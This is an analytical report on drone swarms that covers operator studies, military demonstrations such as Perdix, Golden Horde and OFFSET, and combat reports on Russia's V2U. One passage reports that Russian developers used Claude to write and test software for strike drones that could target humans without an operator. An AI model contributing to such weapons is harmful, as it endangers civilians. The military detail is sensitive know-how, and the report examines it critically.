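An operator who regains contact has to first find out what state the swarm is in. In a doctoral dissertation, *Improving Operator Recognition and Prediction of Emergent Swarm Behaviors*, Walker (2017) tested how well people can do this. In one experiment, 72 people watched videos of 2,048 simulated robots that were gathering, flocking or spreading out. Some of the robots moved at random, and their share rose each time a viewer recognised the pattern correctly.

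On average, people could still recognise the pattern when 85 percent of the robots were moving at random and only about 300 followed the rules. But they were worse at recognising that there was no pattern than at recognising any of the three behaviours. Seeing a pattern that isn't there is the more worrying mistake after jamming, because an operator might see an orderly flock in a swarm that has stopped coordinating.

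Predicting the swarm's movements was harder. In a second experiment, 26 people watched 256 simulated robots for 30 seconds and drew the area they expected the robots to occupy at the end. Walker scored each drawing by dividing its overlap with the true area by the total area the two covered.

| Behaviour | Average score, all predictions | Average score, first 15 seconds only |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading out | 66 percent | 63 percent |
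| Gathering | 43 percent | 34 percent |
| Flocking | 40 percent | 25 percent |

These scores are less bad than they seem, because a drawing with exactly the right size and shape scores only 40 percent if it is off to one side by 43 percent of its width. But people did worst at predicting flocking, especially early on, when the robots had had less time to agree on a direction. An operator who regains contact for only a few seconds would be in a similar position.

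In one experiment, people did just as well when the screen showed only the swarm's centre and two ellipses, one around the whole swarm and one around its middle half, as when it showed every robot. The simpler display is useful when jamming leaves little capacity for data. However, the experiment did not test swarms that had split in two. An ellipse around two subgroups would look like one large swarm, and the mark for its centre could be in the empty space between them.

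### Why it can be better to wait

The operator must next decide when to send a command. Independent robots usually perform worse the longer the operator ignores them, but a swarm can perform better because its members need time to settle after each command. Researchers call this effect neglect benevolence.

Waiting to send a command can save time. Suppose a swarm is climbing towards 100 metres, and its speed in metres per second is always a tenth of the distance left. The operator wants it at 60 metres instead. If the operator sends the new altitude at the start, the swarm slows down as it approaches 60 and takes 41 seconds to get within a metre. If the operator waits 9 seconds, the swarm, still climbing towards 100, has reached 59 and only has to stay there. Waiting a minute is too long, because by then the swarm is almost at 100 metres and has to come back down.

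Nagavalli, Luo and colleagues (2014), in *Neglect Benevolence in Human Control of Robotic Swarms*, proved that this effect exists for a class of linear systems, in which each rate of change is a weighted sum of distances from the goal. They also showed how to calculate the best moment to send a command. Real swarms are not linear when links appear and disappear, so the calculation may not work for a swarm that is splitting.

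In the experiment with 40 simulated robots, Walker and colleagues asked 21 people to steer the swarm around a field and find 40 targets. A target counted as found only if at least six robots detected it at once. Each person did the task with no delay, with a delay of 10 seconds in each direction, and with the same delay plus a display that predicted where the robots would be.

| Condition | Heading commands sent | Algebraic connectivity | Targets found |
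|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 27.8 | 0.084 | 19.9 |
| Delay | 17.8 | 0.111 | 16.7 |
| Delay with prediction | 18.9 | 0.116 | 18.9 |

With a delay, people sent fewer commands and the swarm stayed better connected. Each robot misread every new heading by a random amount, so frequent commands created new disagreements before the robots could average out the old ones. But people with a delay and no predictions found fewer targets, so a better-connected swarm did not necessarily find more of them. The experiment can't separate the effect of sending fewer commands from other effects of the delay.

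A badly timed command can break up a swarm. *Robust Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, a set of lecture slides (Sycara, 2016), gives an example in which an immediate command split the swarm and only four robots reached the goal, whereas all of them reached it when the operator waited. In another example, involving a change of formation, the best time to give the command was after 20.6 seconds, and 10 seconds was too early. These examples show that the effect can be large, but not how often it occurs. Kolling and colleagues add that delays, outside disturbances and errors in sensing or movement make break-up more likely, and jamming can cause several of these at once.

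In *Bounds of Neglect Benevolence in Input Timing for Human Interaction with Robotic Swarms*, Nagavalli, Chien and colleagues (2015) found that, with practice, people learned to wait until close to the best time to send a swarm a command. People did better when the display showed more clearly the values the robots were agreeing on. Such practice may help less after jamming, when the operator doesn't know how many drones have received earlier commands.

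The operator may also reach only a few drones, which then have to pass the command on. It spreads quickly if they relay it by radio, labelled as the operator's command, but slowly if they only change course and let their neighbours follow. In one of Sycara's examples, relaying took 20 steps and following took 4,000. Following is less affected by sensor errors and, unlike relaying, works when drones can see one another but can't exchange radio messages. In either case, a command can't reach a subgroup that has no link to the drones that received it.

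Waiting for the best moment to send a command is risky if contact may fail again. If contact lasts 30 seconds on average and is equally likely to fail at any moment, an operator who waits 20.6 seconds has about an even chance of losing contact before sending the command. The operator can avoid this by sending the command at once with a later start time, so that the drones can pass it on and settle before any of them acts. However, the operator usually can't delay an order to stop an attack, and may have to send it even if it splits the swarm.

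## Military swarm demonstrations and what they disclose

Armed forces can fly larger swarms than most laboratories can afford, and in harsher conditions, but they publish much less about what happens. Their announcements typically give the number of drones and the behaviours the swarm showed, but rarely the number of earlier attempts or of drones that dropped out.

Outsiders often can't tell whether the drones in a demonstration coordinated, and even a specialist can get it wrong. Kallenborn (2020), in *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, uses "drones en masse" for groups whose members don't communicate with one another, much like Verbruggen's proto-swarms. Yet Kallenborn then gives the 2018 Olympic light show as an example of swarm behaviour, although its drones did not respond to one another.

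Jamming would be a better test of whether drones are coordinating. Kallenborn points out that blocking signals between drones can't disrupt those that are simply flown en masse, because they don't exchange any. If jamming such signals doesn't change how a group of drones flies, the drones were not coordinating by radio.

### Perdix

Perdix is a 290-gram drone with a 30-centimetre wingspan and a flying time of just over 20 minutes. On 25 October 2016, three F/A-18 jets released 103 of them over China Lake in California. A test engineer quoted in NAVAIR's *‘60 Minutes’ showcases work at China Lake* said the swarm was more than three times the size of any known earlier launch. When the Department of Defense announced the test in January 2017, it said the swarm had shown "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing", which means adjusting when it loses members.

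William Roper, who ran the Pentagon office behind the project, called the drones "a collective organism, sharing one distributed brain". The team explained in 60 Minutes' *Military Drones* that the drones radio one another their positions and what they are doing, many times a second while they are first dividing up a task. In a smaller test, eight drones received the order to fly down a road and split the job among themselves. The goal was to find a good enough solution quickly rather than the best one.

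Nobody outside the swarm assigned the individual jobs, so the coordination was decentralised, but it was not local. According to the Strategic Capabilities Office's *Perdix Fact Sheet*, every drone communicates with every other, which for 103 drones means 5,253 pairs. Perdix therefore resembles the Cucker–Smale model, in which every bird influences every other, more than it resembles flocks whose members interact only within a limited range. The mission was to patrol three square miles, so if the area was roughly square, any two drones inside it were within about 4 kilometres of each other. Neither the Department nor the Strategic Capabilities Office mentioned any jamming, so the test provides no evidence about what the swarm would do if most pairs of drones lost contact.

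Perdix operators call "plays", such as watching a field, and the drones determine how to carry them out. "Because Perdix cannot change their plays, operators can predict the swarm's behavior", the office wrote in the fact sheet. But in CBS News' *Capturing the swarm*, the producer Mary Walsh said that a Perdix "flies in an unpredictable way" and that even the technicians couldn't control where the drones went. The television crew hired a cameraman who normally films golf balls in flight, and still needed almost two days to work out how to film the drones.

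These two accounts are compatible, because the play sets the task but leaves the paths to the drones. An operator who orders a patrol knows which area the drones will try to cover, but not where any of them will be a minute later. However, the Strategic Capabilities Office published no measurements to support its claim about the group, such as the share of the area that the swarm covered on each of several flights.

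The official accounts also leave out how many drones failed or collided, and what damage the swarm "healed". The size of the swarm is slightly uncertain too, because someone in the broadcast counts 104 drones "alive" after the release. By then, the programme had flown more than 670 Perdix drones, including a swarm of 20 in Alaska in 2015, but the fact sheet has no failure count for those flights either.

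The test is good evidence about the hardware. The drones survived ejection at Mach 0.6 and minus 10 degrees Celsius, and enough of them still worked to form a swarm. The test is much weaker evidence about the swarm's reliability, because a flight of 103 drones is only one trial of the swarm. Even if that trial had gone perfectly, it would not rule out, at 95 percent confidence, that the swarm fails nine times in ten.

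### Golden Horde

The most useful public account of a failure comes from Golden Horde, a programme in which the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) modified Small Diameter Bombs to exchange data by radio after release and divide up targets. F-16s dropped them in three tests.

| Date | Bombs | What they did | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2020 | 2 | Detected a GPS jammer, then agreed on two targets of higher priority | Both hit a preset fail-safe point instead |
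| 19 February 2021 | 4 | Identified a target that appeared during the flight and shared out several targets | Hit their targets at coordinated times |
| 25 May 2021 | 6 | Received a new target from a ground station; two aimed to hit one point together | AFRL reported that the test met its objectives |

In the first test, the bombs compared the jammer with rules that a mission planner had loaded beforehand, and correctly ranked it below other targets. But the bombs carried an incorrect software load, so the new target locations never reached their navigation systems. AFRL's announcement disclosed this fault and described the demonstration as successful. Scott called it "only partial success" in *AFRL completes first Golden Horde collaborative weapon demonstration*.

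This was an ordinary mistake in connecting one part of a weapon to another, not emergent behaviour, but it affected the whole group. If each of two bombs had an independent 10 percent chance of such a fault, both would miss their chosen targets in 1 percent of tests. If the 10 percent chance instead applies to a fault in software that technicians load on every bomb, all the bombs would miss together in 10 percent of tests, whether there were two or a hundred.

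The failure also shows that a swarm's messages don't always predict what it will do. Someone listening to the radio traffic would have expected the two bombs to hit the two targets selected in their messages, but the fail-safe setting was a better guide to where they landed.

Before the second test, the engineers corrected the software and checked it in simulations connected to real hardware (AFRL, 2021). The third test added a ground station to the network, and AFRL (2021) described the new target as a message from outside the swarm. This made the bombs more useful to commanders, but it tested outside control rather than how the bombs behave without it. AFRL did not report jamming of the radio links between the bombs in any of the tests. The GPS jammer interfered with satellite navigation, and the bombs carried a seeker built to find such jammers.

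AFRL cancelled planned flights with collaborative decoys and moved the programme towards simulation. The public record of the collaborative bombs therefore covers three tests and twelve bombs, and it does not include how far any bomb landed from its target.

### How fixed plays limit surprises

Golden Horde and Perdix both use plays to prevent unwanted emergent behaviour. AFRL defines a play as an established group behaviour that the weapons switch on or off when certain conditions are met. Before launch, planners load a playbook of approved plays and rules for what the weapons may do. The rules also specify what happens if the weapons find no acceptable option, according to AFRL's fact sheet *Golden Horde Colosseum*. AFRL calls the weapons "semi-autonomous" because they may attack only targets, or groups of targets, that a person selected during planning.

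Plays reduce the number of cases that engineers have to test. Suppose a playbook has ten plays. If six bombs all run the same play at any one time, there are ten group behaviours and 90 possible switches between them, few enough to examine one by one. If each bomb could choose its own play, there would be a million combinations.

This advantage depends on all the bombs running the same play. If jamming stops half of them from receiving the signal to switch, the group runs two plays at once, a combination the engineers may never have tested. A switch triggered by sensors can also split the group, because one bomb may detect the condition for switching when another does not.

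A play also leaves the drones some freedom. A flocking play could produce either a ring or a parallel formation depending on what the group did earlier, as the same rules did for Couzin's simulated fish. An operator who calls a play therefore knows what kind of action the swarm will attempt, but firm guarantees have to come from limits such as a boundary or a list of permitted targets.

Those limits can go out of date. The fail-safe point in the first Golden Horde test was on a test range, where planners could keep people away. In a war, planners would have to choose such a point before launch, and someone might move there before the bombs arrived.

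### OFFSET

The largest of these programmes was OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), which the Pentagon's research agency DARPA ran from 2017 to 2021. Its goal was to let infantry units use swarms of 250 or more drones in cities, according to *Fort Campbell hosts final field experiment for large-scale drone program* (Steinquest, 2021). Two contractors, Northrop Grumman and Raytheon BBN, each built a swarm of small aircraft and ground robots.

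The two swarms at the final experiment in November 2021 had more than 300 vehicles in total, according to DARPA's *OFFSET Swarms Take Flight in Final Field Experiment* (2021), but no single person controlled that many real vehicles. Janes had reported beforehand that each contractor would try to have one operator control more than 200. C4ISRNET's *Contractors demonstrate single-user drone swarm at DARPA experiment* reported that one Raytheon operator controlled 130 physical drones and 30 simulated ones. Simulated drones can help test whether an operator copes with a crowded screen, but they have only the faults that programmers give them.

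Operators, whom DARPA called swarm commanders, used virtual-reality headsets, tablets and phones to choose tactics from a library, and software turned each tactic into actions for the vehicles. They needed the library because giving each of 130 vehicles one minute of attention would take more than two hours. Outside researchers contributed to the library through a shared exchange.

DARPA's announcement gives no figures for operator workload or vehicle failures, and doesn't mention jamming. *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* (2026) examines swarms whose size changes during a task, as happens when drones crash or regain contact. It cites earlier work on hysteresis in mental workload, meaning that the strain on a person depends on how demanding the task was before as well as how demanding it is now. An operator who has just lost half a swarm may therefore perform differently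 from one who had the smaller number from the start.

The engineers' papers disclose more about what went wrong. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) reports that the team's original radio network caused problems as the swarm grew. These became clear at the third outdoor experiment, and the team changed the network and was then able to run larger swarms. Such problems are easy to miss in small tests, because radio traffic can grow much faster than the swarm. If every robot sends its position to all the others, ten robots receive a total of 90 messages in each round, but a hundred receive 9,900.

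Getting the vehicles into the air was also difficult. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how DARPA deliberately restricted the launch area and deployment time so that teams would have to deal with crowding. If 130 drones take off five seconds apart, the last leaves almost 11 minutes after the first, which by then has used more than half of a 20-minute battery. Even if every drone works perfectly, the swarm may never be in the air together long enough to do its job.

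DARPA deserves some credit for making the test harder in a way that exposed a weakness of large swarms. But the teams knew about the restriction and could plan for it.

### Demonstrations in 2026

On 25 March 2026, Chinese state television showed a system called Atlas, made up of a drone launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026) quotes a Chinese military commentator who credits the system with autonomous coordination. The article doesn't state how many drones flew, how decisions were split between them and the command vehicle, whether anyone jammed them, or whether any failed.

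The same article summarises claims by the state-owned electronics company CETC about Chinese swarms in general. CETC describes decentralised networks that let swarms of identical drones recover from losses and electromagnetic interference, and calls this technology mature. But it also lists resistance to jamming among the areas that still need breakthroughs. Both statements could be true if the swarms can cope with weak interference but not strong interference, though CETC gives no figures to show whether this is the case. CETC also warns that hundreds of drones flying together may look impressive without being effective in combat, and that the industry puts too much emphasis on hype.

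An American demonstration is better documented because a journalist watched it. InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026) is a Ukrainian version of an August report by Katrina Manson, who saw five quadcopters attack a Cold War tank on a farm in Maryland. The software company Auterion organised the flight. The drones flew in a V while an operator picked five spots on the tank in the picture from the lead drone's camera and pressed one button. Each drone then flew the last 200 metres on its own, following its assigned patch of the image. They hit the tank one after another with chalk charges instead of explosives, and one drone caught fire.

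So an operator chose the target and all five aim points, and the drones steered themselves. Manson's account doesn't mention jamming or establish whether the drones exchanged any information during the final dive. If they didn't, the attack was five separate drones homing in on five points, and removing one would not have affected the others. In that case, only the formation flight before the attack might count as a swarm under the definition used for Perdix. Auterion has also flown two swarms of 11 drones at once, and drones running its software used live explosives to destroy three inflatable tanks at a base in Florida.

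The Florida strike was part of Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition with 27 selected participants. In a trial in June 2026, drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Some proposed attacking white civilian Chevrolet pickups parked outside the area of operations, but human commanders rejected the proposals. A Pentagon official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training to recognise white Toyota pickups in the desert.

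This mistake, too, did not depend on interaction between drones. But a swarm without outside control would have had nobody to reject the targets. Designers could have the drones hold fire until a person approves, but then a swarm whose communications are jammed would not attack. They could also add a simple check that refuses any target outside the permitted area, which would have protected these pickups but not a pickup parked inside that area.

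The US Army's trial at Grafenwöhr in Germany on 12 November shows how loosely people use the word "swarm". *US Army tests drone swarms and armed ground vehicles in Germany* (Singsit, 2026) uses the word in its headline and refers to coordinated strikes in its summary. *U.S. Army launches drones from an unmanned ground vehicle in live-fire test* (Defence Industry Europe, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which one drone dropped smoke on a target and several others, launched from a ground vehicle, then struck it autonomously. The account omits how many drones took part in the strike, whether and how they coordinated, and whether anyone jammed them. Soldiers flew another attack drone by hand, using video from its camera.

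On 26 October, uncrewed combat aircraft flew in formation over a range in Nevada. The flight became public on 10 November, when *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers* (Stassis, 2026) reported that they had also practised tactics against aircraft too far away to see. *FQ-44A Fury* (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026), an article in a Greek aviation magazine, gives the number of aircraft as two. *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation* (Comoglio, 2026) makes clear that the account comes from Shield AI, the company whose Hivemind software flew them. The short public descriptions credit the software with the formation but do not specify whether one aircraft led the other.

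Two aircraft are enough to test a radio link and a formation, but many group failures appear only with more. The alpha algorithm, for example, worked for two robots moving in step but not for three. The US Air Force also plans to keep people in charge of these aircraft. *F-22 Pilot Controls FQ-44 Fighter Drone From The Cockpit* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the pilot of a crewed fighter directed one of them for the first time in October, and that such pilots will act as "quarterbacks".

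Other companies are building swarms for an operator to direct. Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials* describes a European system, in flight trials in 2026, that should let one person control a group of drones working together. Successful trials with an operator in contact provide little evidence about how the drones would behave if they lost the link.

### What sponsors choose to release

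The organisations that pay for these demonstrations usually decide which results to publish. Suppose a swarm has a 50 percent chance of failing on each flight, and its sponsor flies it ten times and wants to release films of three successful flights. The chance of at least three successes is about 95 percent, so the sponsor is almost as likely to have three such films as it would be if the swarm never failed.

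The Perdix test was less open to this kind of selection, because the Pentagon agreed to let a television crew film it before anyone knew the result. Roper admitted that he at first didn't want the test "to fail on camera". His decision to allow filming makes the basic success more credible, although the broadcast came more than two months later and the Pentagon kept the detailed data. TWZ's *60 Minutes Does an Infomercial On Drone Swarms For The Pentagon* criticised the programme as too close to advertising.

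Sponsors also choose the conditions. A successful demonstration proves that a swarm can do something at least once under those conditions, which is valuable when people doubt that it is possible. Readers can't calculate a failure rate unless the sponsor also publishes the unsuccessful attempts. They also can't tell how the swarm would cope with an enemy who studies it and adapts, because none of the detailed accounts describes an opponent who was free to do so. Auterion's chief executive likes to let visiting investors drive the target tank, which makes its movements unpredictable, but the investors don't jam the drones. The difference between an unpredictable target and a deliberate opponent could be large, as it was between random and deliberate disturbances in Zhou's simulations.

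Some of the most useful disclosures came from outside the publicity. The OFFSET engineers described their network and launch problems in technical papers well after the final experiment. The public learned about the white pickups because a Pentagon official spoke anonymously to a journalist.

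## Reports of drone groups used in combat

The sponsor of a demonstration can choose what outsiders see. In a war, some evidence reaches the public without the drone makers' consent, because the enemy collects the wreckage and people on the ground watch the attack. But nobody repeats a real attack with one thing changed, as researchers do with experiments in a laboratory, and most reports leave several explanations open.

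### Where the evidence comes from

Wreckage shows which parts a drone carried, but not how it used them. It is also a biased sample, because drones that reach their targets usually destroy themselves. Suppose half of an army's drones need a radio link. If jamming brings down 40 percent of these in one piece, and faults bring down 10 percent of the others in one piece, four out of five wrecks would contain a radio link, and investigators would overestimate how many drones depend on an operator.

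Intelligence agencies choose which findings to publish. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence directorate described a new Russian attack drone, the V2U, and listed its foreign parts in detail, which is useful for arguing for tighter sanctions. According to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition*, the directorate did not address whether the drones can act as a swarm.

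Witnesses can see how drones move but not what coordinates them. Artem Veselov (2026) points out in *Drone Swarms: Where Tactics End and Strategy Begins* that drones following synchronised plans may look much like a swarm from the ground, even if they never communicate. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with 117 drones. Humans, rather than the drones themselves, coordinated the attack through eighteen months of planning.

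Manufacturers have a commercial reason to exaggerate what their drones can do. The Russian company Kronshtadt began promoting swarms in 2021, including a combat aircraft that would command up to ten smaller drones. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a 2026 study from a think tank in Washington, found no public evidence that anyone had used such a swarm in combat. Video can also mislead. Another Russian company, ZALA Aero, reported that its Lancet drones had hit fast-moving sea drones, which suggested that software was steering the final approach. Ukrainian specialists who studied the footage thought the flight path looked more like that of a drone controlled by a person.

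Journalists reported in 2021 that the Israeli army had used a swarm of small drones in Gaza that May to find, identify and attack militants. The reports called this the first use of a swarm in combat but gave almost no detail about how the drones coordinated, so outsiders cannot tell whether any drone changed its behaviour in response to another.

### The V2U

The V2U is a loitering munition, a drone that can search for a target before diving into it and exploding. It takes off from a catapult and carries a warhead of about 3 kilograms. Its first known use in combat was in Ukraine's Sumy region in February 2025.

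Recovered drones contained an Nvidia Jetson Orin computer, a high-quality camera, a satellite positioning module, a laser rangefinder pointing at the ground and a 128-gigabyte drive. Ukrainian intelligence believes the drones navigate by comparing the camera's view with terrain photographs stored on the drive, and says they can search for and select targets on their own. Technical details vary slightly between reports. For example, Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine* lists the computer's carrier board as a Leetop A203, but Long War Journal and CSIS list an A603.

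These parts would let a drone attack without an operator. They are much weaker evidence that drones attack as a group, because a V2U flying alone needs the same camera and computer to navigate.

The evidence for coordination comes mainly from how the drones look and fly. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes six drones that a Ukrainian radio-warfare expert saw on 18 May. Their wings were in different colours, apparently so that the drones could recognise one another. Russia was reportedly launching 30 to 50 of these drones a day, in test groups of two to six.

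CSIS describes formations of six or seven drones flying at staggered heights, which would help each drone keep the others in view. It also suggests that the coloured markings on their wings help them coordinate by sight, but calls this reading "inferential". The colours could also have helped the launch crew tell the drones apart, or helped testers identify them in video. If the drones do coordinate by sight, jamming their radios would not stop them from doing so.

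### Seven drones over a market

On 24 May 2025, Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who has inspected recovered V2U drones, reported that seven V2Us had formed a circle above Velykyi Burluk, a village in the Kharkiv region, before diving. He thought they had detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, and had selected them as targets.

Later accounts differ in ways that affect what the incident proves:

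- Long War Journal describes the drones as using distinct colours on their wings to recognise each other and stay in formation. Calibre Defence mentions colourful markings on only one of the seven.
- Calibre Defence calls the incident an attempted strike, and Long War Journal refers to strikes.
- CSIS adds that the group had "deviated from a preplanned mission" after detecting the vehicles and civilians.

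A departure from the mission would be the most important of these details, because it would mean that the group had done something its planners had not specifically ordered. A witness on the ground can see drones circling but can't tell whether the mission plan included it. Someone would need to check the plan, from a drone's memory or from the Russian unit that launched the drones.

The number of articles about the attack also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Long War Journal and Calibre Defence both relied on Beskrestnov, and CSIS's account closely resembles his, so the later accounts may add no evidence beyond his.

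### A modem in June, none in October

The published accounts seem to contradict each other about whether an operator can control a V2U. CSIS writes in its summary that the drone lacks the communication parts an operator would need to control it. But Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (2025) lists a modem-router with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and reports that a pilot could fly the drone through its camera over the mobile network.

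The interception dates largely resolve the contradiction. In its detailed account, CSIS reports that drones intercepted in June and July 2025 had modems, while those intercepted in October and November had no modem or other external communication system. The Russians had apparently removed the modems, which left no control signal to jam.

The attack on Velykyi Burluk took place in May, before this change, so one or more of the seven drones may have had a pilot. A person could have steered one drone while the others followed it, as in the experiments with a few informed leaders. The drones recovered in autumn are good evidence that later V2Us flew without outside control, but not that the group in May did.

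The fewer autumn wrecks investigators examined, the less their findings show about V2Us in general. Finding no modem in three randomly chosen wrecks, for example, would not rule out at 95 percent confidence that 60 percent of V2Us had one. Russia may also have been using several versions at once, since engineers had built a reconnaissance model with extra batteries and a parachute in place of the warhead.

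Removing the modem strengthens the case that the drones are autonomous but makes coordination by radio less likely. Long War Journal had presumed that V2Us could communicate with each other by mobile data or Wi-Fi, and Calibre Defence listed a radio relay among the parts. If the later drones carried no radio at all, they may coordinate by sight through their cameras, the only other channel anyone has suggested, or each may fly its own mission.

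### Coordination or seven copies of one program

Seven drones could circle and dive together without reacting to one another. Each might have the instruction "if you see several vehicles, circle above them for two minutes, then dive". If all seven flew to the same village and detected the same vehicles, they would form a circle, which would look to a witness like a group decision.

The two explanations predict different things:

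| What an observer could check | If the drones respond to one another | If each follows the same program alone |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps around the circle | Fairly even, and they close up when a drone is lost | Depend on when each drone arrived |
| Choice of targets | Drones avoid targets that others have taken | Several drones may choose the most conspicuous target |
| Response to a threat | Spreads to drones that could not detect the threat | Only drones that detect the threat respond |
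| Wing markings painted over | The formation loosens, if the drones rely on the markings | No change |

A video from above could show how evenly the drones were spaced. If seven drones joined the circle at random points, there would be a 1 in 64 chance that every gap was at least half as wide as in a perfectly even ring. Spacing this even would therefore suggest that the drones were adjusting to one another, unless the crew had launched them at regular intervals.

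The targets could also help show whether the drones divided them up among themselves. If seven drones each chose at random among ten vehicles, they would all choose different ones only about 6 percent of the time. But planners could also have given each drone a different part of the village, so separate targets alone would not prove that the drones had coordinated.

CSIS reports that when air defences shoot down one V2U, the others take evasive action and then regroup. This would be strong evidence of interaction if the survivors, like the unsighted whirligig beetles in the experiment, could not have detected the attack themselves, but they may have seen the explosion or the interceptor. Beskrestnov had reported that the Russians were training individual V2Us to dodge interceptor drones, which could explain why they scatter. They could also regroup without responding to one another if they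 were all heading for the same point.

The best evidence would be the drone's software. If it contains a routine that uses a neighbour's position to choose a course, the drones can coordinate, and investigators could run copies of the program together to see what they do. Ukrainian specialists have analysed some recovered V2U software, and CSIS reports that it suggested the Russians were developing a version for deliveries. But CSIS bases its account of coordination on how the drones flew and on photographs of their wings.

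Militarnyi's *Russians Used Claude to Develop Software for Drone Swarms* (2026) reports that a group of Russian developers used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to write and test software for strike drones. Anthropic disclosed the case in September 2026. The drones were meant to exchange information and keep operating if some were lost. The system had "human" as one of its target categories and could select targets and order attacks without an operator.

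In this case, outsiders know something about the intended rules but not how a real swarm behaves under them. Anthropic could not verify the developers' claim that they had funding from the Russian defence ministry and other state bodies. The case is good evidence that people were trying to build such a swarm, but not that anyone had used one in combat.

### Swarmer's software in Ukraine

The case for real coordination is stronger on the Ukrainian side. The company Swarmer licenses its software to drone manufacturers. According to Veselov, the operator sets the mission and the target area, and the drones can then divide up reconnaissance and strike roles, change their routes and adjust when one of them is lost. They also decide among themselves which will attack first and when. If this description is right, the drones form a true swarm.

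A human operator still confirms the target and makes the final decision on whether to engage, according to Alex Fink, who heads Swarmer's American business, and a co-author (Fink and Westlake, 2026, in *NATO Drones*). They write that the software helps work out which drone is best placed to continue, based on its location, payload and chances of survival.

An operator who approves an attack therefore knows the target but may not know which drone will strike it or exactly when. The timing could matter a great deal if people are moving around nearby, since a truck that stands alone when the operator approves the strike may have someone beside it two minutes later. Designers could limit this risk by making each approval expire after a few seconds, but the drones might then need a new approval that jamming prevents them from receiving.

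The groups are small. Veselov mentions three, eight or "even twenty-five" drones, and considers this far from coordinating hundreds. Small groups are also easier to test. Engineers can try all 6 orders in which three drones can attack, but eight drones can attack in 40,320 orders.

Swarmer says it has experience from more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. The company gave the same figure in February and September 2026, so it is a rounded minimum rather than a running count. In February, it implied an average of roughly 150 missions a day.

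That is far more flying than any laboratory swarm has done. But the figure does not separate missions flown by several coordinating drones from those in which the software helped a single drone. It also comes without a count of failures, so outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate.

The missions also had operators, though Fink and Westlake write that drones can continue to navigate, exchange information and divide up tasks when communications are disrupted. A published record of what the drones did during such disruptions would be much more useful than the total number of missions for judging how a swarm behaves without outside control.

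### One operator for several drones

Other Ukrainian units use groups of drones that behave much more predictably because they coordinate less. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026), published on 6 November, describes cargo drones that take off one after another and fly to a designated point without satellite navigation. The operator marks an area on a map, and the system calculates collision-free routes for the whole group. The operator can switch between drones with one click and takes manual control only in the final minutes.

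If the system fixes the routes in advance, the drones resemble a light show more than a swarm. A person flies each drone for the final minutes and can fly only one at a time, so if each landing takes two minutes, the drones must arrive at least two minutes apart or wait. The ministry reports that one battalion doubled its deliveries within a month of using the system. This is useful evidence about logistics, but not about how the drones would divide up work if they lost their operator.

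In this arrangement, the human controls the last part of the flight, whereas the V2U without a modem has no human involvement after launch. Calling both "drone groups" hides this difference, which matters most for prediction.

Much of the Ukrainian interest in drone groups comes from a shortage of soldiers rather than a wish for autonomous groups. Mukhina (2026), in *One pilot, five bombers*, reports that the unit Lasar's Group has put a single operator in charge of a whole raid by five bomber drones because of this shortage.

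Links between drones don't prove group decisions either. *'Very difficult to defeat'* (Moroziuk, 2026) describes Russia's use of mesh networks, in which each drone can pass on signals for others, in long-range attack drones aimed at Kyiv. Such a network could let drones share out targets, but it could also extend outside control by carrying an operator's commands and the drones' camera video over longer distances. Veselov found no public evidence that Russia's large Shahed attack drones negotiate targets or reorganise an attack together.

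Drones that each operate autonomously do not necessarily form a swarm, because they might not respond to one another. On 2 December 2026, Russia struck Kyiv with drones that used an autonomous guidance system, according to Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator.

### Whether any swarm has surprised its designers

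None of these reports documents a group behaviour that surprised the drones' designers. The attack on Velykyi Burluk comes closest, but even if the drones left their planned route, their designers may have intended them to attack whatever targets they came across. Long War Journal suggests two possible explanations, neither of which requires any interaction between the drones. The drones may have been unable to tell civilian from military targets reliably, or their programmers may have chosen to treat civilian vehicles as targets because both armies use them.

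The clearest malfunction in these reports involved a single drone. In footage published in January 2024, a Lancet locked on to an armoured vehicle, then turned away at the last moment and hit a pile of debris. Observers could recognise this as a failure because the footage showed the intended target, but they usually don't know what a group of drones was meant to do.

The lack of documented surprises is weak evidence that swarms are predictable. A drone that has no modem and explodes on impact sends nothing back, so its designers may never learn that the group behaved strangely. If they do find out, they have good reason to keep quiet, since the enemy could exploit the fault. If five surprises had occurred, each with a 10 percent chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would still be 59 percent.

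The lack of reported surprises is equally weak evidence that armies are hiding failures. Most of the groups in these reports are small, follow planned routes or attack targets that a person has chosen, so they have had few chances to behave unexpectedly. We would expect few reports of surprises from such groups even if larger swarms without outside control were very unpredictable.

The lack of reports about Kronshtadt's swarms is more informative, because Russia has been willing to try unfinished weapons in combat. Ukrainian soldiers could have noticed a large coordinated attack and would have had good reason to report it. But if they saw a swarm circle a village, they could not tell whether its designers had expected it to.

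## Legal review of swarm weapons under Article 36

Most states have a legal duty to examine a new weapon before they use it, so a state that launches a swarm should know what the swarm's designers expect it to do. The duty comes from Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 36 requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances.

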